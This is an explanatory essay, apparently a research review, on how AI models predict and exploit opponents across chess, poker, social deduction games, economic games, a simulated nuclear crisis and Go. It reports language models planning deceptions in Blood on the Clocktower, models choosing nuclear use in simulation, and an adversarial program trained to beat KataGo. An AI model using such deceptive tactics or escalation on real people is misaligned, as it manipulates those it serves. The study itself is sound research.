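When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%, so all five people outscored the best model. An outside audit found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens before answering, so some of the failures had nothing to do with chess. The second version of the benchmark, from October 2026, prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off and to move immediately if its token budget runs out. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and got broadly similar scores, so unfinished answers were probably not the main reason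 for the low results. The 40% ceiling describes the models of 2025 and may not hold for those released since.

A correct answer is also only indirect evidence of planning, because Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved nearly all of a different set of puzzles without external search.

### Poker and Werewolf

In 2025, Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play each other in public. Its chess ratings come only from games between models, so they don't show how the models compare with people or chess engines. In February 2026, Kelly announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess. They also led in Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models.

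According to Kelly, language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition", which narrow down the moves worth considering, and their written reasoning uses strategic ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. These ideas appear in every chess textbook, so a model could write about them even if they had no effect on its move. In the more specific Werewolf example, the Gemini models noticed when a player's votes didn't match that player's public statements, and used this to win over their teammates. This requires comparing what another player says with what they do, but not predicting their next move.

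Game Arena added two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at the same time, to test whether models can infer an opponent's cards and adapt to the opponent's style. A poker ranking can't isolate either skill, because a program can also win as Libratus did, without trying to exploit its opponents' habits.

*Poker Arena* tries to avoid this problem by measuring nine aspects of play separately, such as how well a model sizes its bets and how well it uses its position at the table. Seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 sessions. If all seven played in every session, equally skilled models would each have finished first about seven times. But Claude ranked only fifth on the average of the nine measures.

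One possible explanation is that winnings depend on who else is playing. A model with ordinary technique can make a lot of money if it happens to bet aggressively against rivals that fold too often. Another is that the nine measures give too much weight to skills that rarely decide a hand. *Poker Arena* concludes that being consistent across the nine skills mattered more than excelling at one, which would fit a winner with no outstanding strength and no serious weakness.

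The models could also keep notes within a hand, across a session and between sessions. Unlike Ataraxos, they could therefore learn how each rival played. Memory that lasted between sessions helped some models and hurt others, so a record of an opponent's past play is useful only if the model draws the right conclusions from it.

### Splitting skill between games

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition that used a different game for each kind of reasoning about other players. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, ranging from small retrained models to larger systems with structured prompts, memory and the ability to run code.

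| Game | Players | What the organisers wanted to test |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Modelling an opponent over repeated rounds |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Building trust and detecting betrayal |
| Codenames | 4 | Working out how a partner will read a clue |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Keeping up a deception, and seeing through one |

In Colonel Blotto, both players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Suppose each side has 20 troops for three battlefields and our opponent keeps sending 10, 5 and 5. We can give up the first battlefield, send 10 to each of the others and win two out of three every round. But an opponent who predicts this can send 1, 11 and 8 and win the first two. Predicting the opponent is therefore valuable in this game, although an agent can also do well just by being hard to predict.

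The organisers found that the rankings were more meaningful in some games than in others. Those for Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma were fairly easy to interpret. The Codenames rankings partly reflected whether agents could follow the game's restrictions on clues. In Secret Mafia, a few models made so many invalid moves that an agent could climb the rankings by surviving while others failed, whether or not it lied well. Rule-breaking also distorted the chess results, making some models look worse than their moves deserved.

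Difficulty following the rules remained a major limit on performance across the competition. The best systems repeatedly relied on explicit structure that their designers had built around the language model, so some of the credit for their wins may belong to the designers rather than to anything the models learned.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complicated. Each player belongs to a good team or an evil team and has a role with a special power. The evil players know who their teammates are, and one of them is the Demon. The good players start out knowing only their own roles. Every day all the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good players win if they execute the Demon before it kills them all.

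The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports on 386 games between language models, which cost him about $20,000 to set up and run. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 430 Elo points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. With that gap, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win about 92% of games between the two.

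In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5:

1. The Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. An evil teammate called Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the team even if he is dead. He privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He pointed out that the good team might have an Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player, and that this would make Harper more believable.
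3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players voted to execute him.
4. The real Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, and concluded that Harper's information was genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, went on killing at night, and won.

A little probability shows why the trick worked. Suppose the good players think at first that Harper is equally likely to be the Investigator or an evil player pretending to be one. A real Investigator, let's say, always accuses someone evil, while an impostor accuses a teammate with probability $t$. Once the Undertaker confirms that Alex was evil, the chance that Harper is honest is

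$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5t} = \frac{1}{1 + t}.$$

The good players should be 91% sure that Harper isn't an impostor if impostors sacrifice a teammate only 10% of the time, but only 67% sure if impostors do it half the time. So the sacrifice works best against players who don't expect it, much as a bluff does in poker.

The Baron's message is unusually direct evidence of planning around what other players will infer. It describes a future event (the Undertaker learning a role), the belief that event would produce and the benefit to the team. Private reasoning can be a poor guide to what caused a model's action, but Harper received this message and did what it proposed.

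One game can't show how general the ability is or how often such plans fail, and Patel picked this one because it impressed him. Sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is a familiar tactic among people who play these games, so Astra may have recalled it rather than invented it. It still had to recognise that the Baron was the right teammate to sacrifice and that an Undertaker could turn his death into evidence.

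In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6 and set a trap that depended on an event that hadn't happened yet. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one of his teammates would become the new Demon if he died. That teammate called for his execution instead of defending him. She added that if the game continued afterwards, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint, because he would be the last thing left unexplained. He really was the Saint, and executing the Saint gives the evil team an immediate win. She noted in her private reasoning that the village would have no way of knowing she had become the Demon. The Saint agreed to the plan.

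Patel also says that the games expose weaknesses in how current models reason and strategise over long periods. Models from different companies seem to differ too. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of the results on a Spanish-language company blog, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did almost equally well when lying. OpenAI's lead came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. Opus 5.5's good players accepted Harper after a single confirmation. Some of the deception in these games may therefore look brilliant only because the opponents were gullible.

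### Why chess and bluffing give different impressions

The chess results are older. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 17 months before Astra, and progress in between was fast. According to Blanco, Astra stood 580 points above GPT-5.4, which came out only six months earlier, and that gap is enough to win about 97% of games. We would need to test the same models at both kinds of game to know how large the contrast is.

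Keeping track of the board also makes chess harder for a language model. Each move changes the position slightly, and if the model misplaces one piece, its next move can be illegal or disastrous. o4-mini improved when it was given the board in a different format, which suggests that this matters a lot. Earlier models had similar trouble with a simpler game. In ARC Prize's *SnakeBench*, models steered snakes around a grid, and most of them crashed because they misread the board or lost track of where their own snake was. In a bluffing game, most of what a player needs to remember is text, such as accusations, claims and votes. These are all in the transcript, so a model can look back at them instead of reconstructing the current state.

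Training data probably matters as well. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about people arguing, negotiating and deceiving, much of which explains why they acted as they did. The training data also includes many chess games, but a list of moves rarely includes what each player was considering. The improvement in Qwen3-8B after extra chess training fits this explanation, although nobody has run the corresponding comparison for bluffing.

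A chess engine exploits a mistake the same way no matter who makes it, but a lie in Patel's games only has to convince other language models, which were trained on much of the same text and may judge the same stories plausible. An experienced human player might have been suspicious that the Baron was so easy to catch. Each team also consisted of copies of one model, so teammates may have interpreted each other's hints more easily than a mixed group would.

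### What a relative rating leaves out

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model on Patel's list would not change any predicted result. Astra's 430-point lead over Opus 4.6 could mean that Opus 4.6 is a beginner by human standards and Astra is average, or that both are better than any person. The 758 rating in LLM Chess is easier to compare with human play because it is tied to an engine whose levels have estimated ratings on a human chess website.

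Rating players with a single number also assumes that they fall into one order of strength. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, another always paper and the third always scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so they get equal ratings, and Elo predicts an even contest for every pair, even though every result is certain. Bluffing games can produce similar cycles, since a lie that fools a trusting player may fail against a suspicious one, who may in turn disbelieve honest teammates.

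A single rating across all roles doesn't show whether a model earned it by lying well or by detecting lies, which use predictions of other players in different ways. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports separate ratings by role for seven models at Werewolf. This makes it easier to see which of these a model does well, although each pair of models played only ten matches.

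*MINDGAMES* has frozen a set of its best low-error agents so that future systems can play the same opponents. This stops the standard from drifting as new models join. But the set comes from the division for models with fewer than nine billion parameters, so beating it is little evidence of how a system would do against the strongest ones. If these agents share a habit, such as trusting any player after one claim proves true, a newcomer can score well by exploiting it without playing any better against opponents who don't have it.

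## Experiments that measure prediction of an opponent

A player's win rate depends on its other skills as well as on how well it predicts its opponent. To measure prediction separately, researchers ask a language model what another player believes or will do next and check its answer. They can also change the information the model has about its opponent and see whether it plays better.

### False-belief stories

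Psychologists devised the earliest tests of this kind for children. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves them to his coat. The child must then say where Anna will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, and to give it the child has to separate what Anna believes from what is true.

Language models became good at these stories in the early 2020s, and in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that they might have developed theory of mind spontaneously. The same year, Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. Suppose Anna watches through a window as Ben takes the keys out of the drawer and puts them somewhere else. She knows where they are, but a system that has learned how these stories usually end may still answer "the drawer". The standard versions appear in many psychology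 textbooks, so a correct answer could come from memory.

Those models are now several generations old. A more lasting limitation, as Xie and colleagues point out, is that the evidence in a story is fixed. Anna never reacts to the reader, whereas an opponent in a game learns something about us from every move we make and may be trying to predict us too. Long before language models, psychologists also warned that a person can fully understand the concept of belief and still not think about other people's beliefs unless prompted.

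### Guessing what others will guess

Unlike the stories, a number-guessing game requires players to take each other's reactions into account. Everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average (80% in some versions) wins. The best choice depends on what the others choose, which depends on what they expect. Researchers use the same levels of reasoning to describe human players.

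| Level | Assumption about the others | Guess for two-thirds | Guess for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, picks at random | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | They are at level 0 | 33 | 40 |
| 2 | They are at level 1 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | They are at level 2 | 15 | 26 |
| No limit | They reason without limit too | 1 | 1 |

Reasoning too much further than the other players can lose the game. Suppose the target is 80% of the average guess and we play with four people who all guess 40. If we guess 1, the average is 32.2 and the target is about 26, which is closer to 40 than to 1, so we lose. Any whole number from 17 to 39 would win. We therefore need to predict the others' level of reasoning, but only roughly.

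*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the 80% version to test an opponent-modelling module built around GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After each round, GPT-4o writes an explanation of what the opponent did, including what it may have believed. The module turns these explanations into a diagram, with arrows from what the opponent could observe, through its supposed beliefs, to its action. GPT-4o then makes a forecast by following the arrows one step at a time. Cao, Xu and colleagues added the module's parts one by one and played each version against a GPT-4o that simply reasoned step by step.

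| Version | Forecast error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows straight from observations to actions | 30.4% | 19% |
| With supposed beliefs in between | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely confirmed beliefs removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of reasoning that had led to correct forecasts | 25.3% | 61% |

The win rate rose as forecasts improved, but not in proportion. The arrows from observations to actions reduced the forecast error by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 15 points. Adding beliefs reduced the error by only 3.3 more points but raised the win rate by 32 points. Perhaps many of the earlier guesses had been just outside the winning range, or perhaps writing about beliefs helped GPT-4o choose its number in a way that the forecast error doesn't measure.

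The diagram may have contributed only a little to this result. K-Level Reasoning, an existing method that prompts a model to work through the levels in the table, won 54% of games against the same opponent, which is within the 11-point uncertainty that Cao and colleagues give for their own 61%. The opponents were also the same model, GPT-4o, with different prompts, so it may have predicted them more easily than it would predict people or other companies' models.

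However, a weak player can use information about an opponent that it failed to work out for itself. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's finished opponent model (its diagram and examples) to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, Llama's forecast error against the same opponent fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%.

### Hide-and-seek with known probabilities

In most games, researchers can check a forecast only against what the opponent did, and a good forecast of a random choice will often look wrong. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by programming the opponents. Their game is repeated hide-and-seek, which has the same structure as matching pennies, and each match lasts 50 rounds. One opponent chooses at random but favours one of the two actions, and another repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. Others form beliefs about the player they face.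 The simplest of these learns how often the player chooses each action. The next assumes the player learns in that simple way, and the one above it allows for the possibility that the player is modelling it as well.

The researchers had the opponents' code, so before every round they knew $b$, the probability the opponent assigned to the other player choosing action 1, and $q$, the probability that the opponent would itself choose action 1.

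Suppose we are the seeker and want to match the opponent's action. The opponent believes that we will choose action 1 with probability $b = 0.8$, so it chooses action 1 with probability only $q = 0.3$. If we work this out from the history of play, our forecast is 0.3 and our best response is action 0. A forecast of 0.49 would lead to the same choice, but one of 0.51 would lead to the opposite choice. The score only shows whether a forecast was above or below one half, which is why Xie and colleagues measured the forecasts directly.

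Qwen2.5-7B improved after fine-tuning on examples labelled with the best reply to the opponent's move. Against the most sophisticated opponent in its training, its average score per match as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3, and its average as hider rose from −14.4 to −1.2. The share of rounds it won as seeker rose from about 36% to about 52%.

That is a large improvement, but a player who tossed a coin would average zero against any opponent. Over the 20 matches in each test, that player's average would usually fall within about three points of zero, so the fine-tuned model's scores are hard to distinguish from coin-tossing. The original model lost 64% of rounds, so it must have been predictable enough for its opponent to exploit. Fine-tuning may have taught the model little more than to be less predictable.

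Another version of the model, fine-tuned to state the opponent's strategy and next action before choosing, also improved at the game, and its reports of the opponent's beliefs fit this explanation. Its reports of $b$ had a mean squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a constant guess of one half, so the model was typically off by about 13 percentage points and the constant guess by about 10. The sample was again only six short histories, and the constant guess was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were mostly close to one half.

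Fine-tuning can teach forecasting when the labels are the probabilities themselves. In a larger test, with 60 matches, training on $q$ reduced the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. But the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. On a new set of matches, removing this description increased the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had apparently learned to predict opponents whose type was already identified for it. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on prompts without it by about a third, although forecasts of the simplest learner got worse.

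GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, had a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues tested three steps separately:

- Following known rules. Given the exact rules of an opponent's program, GPT-5.4 calculated $q$ to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. It can therefore carry out the nested calculations about what each player expects.
- Inferring the opponent's beliefs. When GPT-5.4 saw only the history of play, its forecast error over 24 matches was 0.064. Asking it to report the opponent's belief as well reduced this to 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. The belief reports had more than twice the error of a constant guess.
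- Using a correct belief. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of $b$ with the true value, its choices agreed with the best action in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36, or 96.3% instead of 66.7%. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

The 54 decisions in the last test came from only six matches. A simple rule is also enough to turn the true belief into a good choice, because a hider who expects its opponent to choose action 1 will lean towards action 0. Still, GPT-5.4 did much worse with beliefs taken from other matches, so its performance depended on the content of the belief and not merely on being given a number.

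Together, these tests indicate that GPT-5.4 has difficulty with the first step, estimating the opponent from the history of play. Ten rounds is not much evidence, but it was enough for a predictor trained on similar matches to reach an error of 0.019 on the same histories. That predictor had learned in advance what these opponents were like, while GPT-5.4 had to consider every way an unknown player might behave.

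### Newly generated games and a disclosed opponent

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in games with many more possible actions. The GENSTRAT program invents two-player betting games with hidden cards, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular game in training. One game has an eight-card deck, a round in which players can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and a three-point penalty for each king. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

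The researchers also had three language models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, as programs that the other models could play against. The models played the same deals with and without a description of their opponent's program in addition to the rules. The description improved their results by 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The strongest and weakest models in the tournament differed by about three chips a game.

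For five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, though sampling error can push a score slightly above 1.

| Model | With the opponent's strategy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could respond almost perfectly to an opponent when given a written description of it. This is much harder than the hide-and-seek version, because the player has to trace the opponent's program through several rounds of betting. Llama 3.3 70B did not benefit from the same information on these five games, so an accurate prediction only helps a player that can use it to plan.

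Another language model then scored 9,778 samples of the players' written reasoning on how much it dealt with hidden cards, planning ahead and the opponent. More reasoning about hidden cards correlated with better results in the games where hidden cards mattered most, as did more planning in games where the best move depended on later play. More reasoning about the opponent did not correlate with better results, even in the games where the choice of action depended most on who the opponent was. The strongest models' lead over the weakest was smaller in those games.

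This doesn't mean that thinking about opponents is useless. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponents. As Shadarevian and colleagues also point out, the models therefore had very little to base a prediction on. A model could also do well without predicting a particular opponent. On 27 games small enough to solve exactly, the five strongest models tested broke even against an equilibrium strategy. Unlike that strategy, they rarely randomized their play, but an opponent with no memory can't learn to exploit this.

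### Stated reasons in the prisoner's dilemma

Repeated games give a player more evidence about its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with well-known hand-written strategies. One of these, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Successful strategies gained copies from one phase of a tournament to the next, and unsuccessful ones died out. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew this chance. It matters a great deal, as we can see by calculating the expected points against tit-for-tat (ignoring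 the tournaments' 30-round limit).

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on just 2% of its moves and grew from two of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% and was eliminated by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini's change of approach strategic, which seems fair, but the change required hardly any prediction of the opponent. In such short matches, defecting scores higher even against tit-for-tat, and a player can work this out from the rules with some arithmetic. Gemini discussed the opponent's strategy in fewer than a third of the explanations that the researchers analysed from this tournament.

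In longer matches, it helps to recognise the opponent. It is best to cooperate with tit-for-tat but defect against a player who chooses at random, since nothing we do will affect that player's next move. A hand-written program that tries to identify its opponent performed best in the 10% tournament with newer models. It considers four possible strategies for its opponent, updates their probabilities after each move and responds to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. Each tournament ran only once, so chance may have affected the order.

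The language models wrote a short rationale for every move, 31,949 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models read a tenth of them and judge whether each one modelled the opponent. About three-quarters did. The two judges disagreed on 13% of the rationales because one required a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while the other accepted any reasoning from past moves, such as "they defected, so I will defect", which is the rule tit-for-tat itself follows.

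Some of the rationales contain specific, correct predictions. Facing a program that alternates between cooperating and defecting, Gemini described the pattern and correctly predicted that the program would defect next. It then explained that defecting was the better choice whatever the opponent did, so by that reasoning the prediction made no difference to its move.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

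The rationales weren't scored for accuracy, but in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) went on to collect forecasts that can be scored. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time.

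The 30 possible actions form an escalation ladder. Each action has a value used for scoring, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Nuclear signalling has a value of 125 and limited nuclear use 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these values.

| Model making the forecast | Average error | Average of actual action minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
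|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, and Gemini expected too much aggression. Payne describes the forecasts as generally accurate, but that is hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action. The models' average action was usually worth between 180 and 200 points, so an average error of 85 isn't small. The three models also had different rivals to predict. Gemini was probably the hardest to forecast, because it acted in line with its own signals only half the time, compared with about three-quarters for the other two. Gemini's last place is therefore stronger evidence that it forecasts poorly, since its own rivals were mostly the two more consistent models.

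The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but lost all three deadline games against GPT-5.2. In one of these, a contest for mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. On the last turn, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had chosen the same conventional operations for five turns and had "no incentive to de-escalate or change tactics", and forecast that it would choose them again. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", then used nuclear weapons and won.

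Claude's forecast was a sensible extrapolation from the record, but it missed the reason for GPT-5.2's restraint, which was that a player with more turns left can wait. Claude had the deadline and the score, which were enough to show that this reason would soon no longer apply. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

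Payne argues that the models show a rich theory of mind and produced their assessments of their rivals unprompted. But the set-up required an assessment of the rival on every turn, so we can't tell whether the models would have made one without being asked. A convincing description of a rival's character is also weaker evidence than a correct forecast, as Gemini's warning shows. The deadlines also came with different crisis scenarios, which may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

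### Whether a stated forecast drives the choice

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that writing a rationale is how their models decide on a move, because a model produces the explanation and the move as one piece of text. If a model wrote down a forecast but chose its action in some other way, the forecast would reveal little about how it plays. They also point out that the explanations vary with the moves. After an opponent defected, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo retaliated 76% of the time when their rationales modelled the opponent and never when they didn't.

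The second argument is weak. Anyone explaining a retaliation will almost certainly mention the defection that provoked it, and the more lenient judge counted any reasoning from past moves as opponent modelling, so the correlation may come largely from the definition. A mistake by Gemini is better evidence. In the tournament where matches averaged 1.33 rounds, Gemini wrote in one rationale that it expected four rounds, argued that cooperation would be worthwhile over that period, and made one of its very rare decisions to cooperate. The mistaken estimate seems to have led to the wrong move, but this is a single case.

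To test whether Qwen2.5-7B acts on its predictions, Xie and colleagues asked it, before fine-tuning, to state the opponent's next action, then its own best action, and then its final choice. The final choice always matched the stated best action. But the stated best action was correct given its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 of 1,000 as hider. A tendency to name the opposite of the predicted action would explain much of this difference, because the opposite is correct for a hider and wrong for a seeker.

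Training can remove the inconsistency without improving the forecasts. One run of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for both consistent and accurate answers. Afterwards, each step followed from the one before in over 99% of decisions, but the model's forecasts were still worse than a constant guess, and it lost points on average. A choice that follows from a forecast therefore doesn't show that the model has understood its opponent.

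Asking a model for a forecast can also change how it plays, for better or worse. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy and next action before choosing, its score as hider against the most sophisticated of the main opponents rose by 9 points a match, while its score as seeker barely changed. With a similar request, Qwen2.5-32B's score against the simple opponent that repeats winning choices fell by about 27 points a match as seeker and 32 as hider, although the compared runs also differed in other ways. Any effect of the request need not come from the forecast being right.

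Stronger evidence that a model uses information about its opponent comes from changing that information and checking whether the model's choice changes. GPT-5.4 chose much better with true beliefs than with beliefs from other matches, and in GENSTRAT the stronger models exploited a program far more fully once they had its description. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B were much less sensitive, changing only about 10% of their final actions when the true belief was replaced with one from another match. This figure understates the belief's influence, because some replacements didn't call for a different action, but it suggests that these models often chose without relying on the belief.

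In the GPT-5.4 and GENSTRAT tests, the researchers supplied the information instead of taking it from the model's own forecast. A more direct test would edit a forecast the model has just written and then let the model continue. In the mineral crisis, for instance, researchers could replace Claude's prediction of more conventional operations with a prediction of nuclear use, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether Claude prepares for nuclear use.

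## Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

Weaknesses in a program can stay hidden for much longer than the three weeks Niemeijer had to find one in Ataraxos. Go professionals and enthusiasts had been practising since 2019 with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any person. In 2022, researchers trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The new program learned to beat KataGo in nearly every game, although beginners could beat the new program.

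### Groups, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the open has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When a player fills the last liberty of an opponent's group, the group comes off the board.

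A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe permanently, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Other groups survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around them. Determining whether a group will survive can require looking many moves ahead, but strong players often judge it at a glance.

A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones around some enemy stones. The same rules apply to it as to any other group, so the opponent has to fill its liberties on the inside as well as the outside to capture it. The ring's owner can often save it by capturing the stones inside first.

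### Training an adversary against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that uses a network to guide a tree search, much as AlphaZero does. KataGo measures its search in visits, which are roughly the same as AlphaZero's simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked was superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

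The adversary program could run any position through KataGo's network and get the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it sampled a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. It therefore had an exact model of how KataGo would play without search, while KataGo's search treated the adversary as another KataGo.

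A player that moves at random learns little from losing to a superhuman one, so the adversary first trained against early versions of KataGo with no search. It moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose, and ended its training against KataGo with 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. This failed once KataGo searched even a little, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack. Its training took about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo, and about 14% as much computing power.

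### How the trap closes

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move:

1. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead.
3. From move 74, it slowly surrounded the KataGo stones that enclosed this group, and led KataGo to join them into a ring.
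4. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, and with it the game.

In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until very late, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
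|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Its win rates in the last two rows are uncertain by more than 10 points either way, but even 50% would be remarkable against KataGo at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% at 4,096 visits, so it is highly exploitable, however well it plays against people.

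The adversary is a weak player. A novice on the team beat it comfortably, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating scale can't account for all three results.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a professional would beat any opponent almost every time. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports a similar weakness in ELF OpenGo and Fine Art.

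The trained adversary did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves in those games. Pelrine had learned a general idea that he could adapt to another program even without access to its network.

### Why search missed the danger

A tree search corrects its network's errors only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately than the current one. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until just before the capture. If a line of play stopped two moves before the capture, the network's estimate at the end was as wrong as at the beginning, and averaging thousands of these estimates didn't correct the error.

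The search also rarely got as far as the capture. When all moves look about equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network gives them. Suppose the capture is six moves away, counting both players' moves, and the network gives each of the necessary moves a 10% probability. Out of $N$ visits, about

$$N \times 0.1^6$$

will reach the capture. That is 0.004 for 4,096 visits and 10 for 10 million. If the capture is eight moves away, even 10 million visits will probably miss it.

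The real adversary learned to set deeper traps in much this way. Against an earlier version, trained against KataGo with less search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture.

More search helped with the shallower traps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

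A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, similarly suggested that the network rates the crucial moves so low that the search almost never tries them. This explanation doesn't require a fault in KataGo's search, which works well when the network's errors are small and scattered. Here the network made the same large error in every position along the way.

### What the activations show

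Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to find where the error arises. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best move, the liberties and the fate of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

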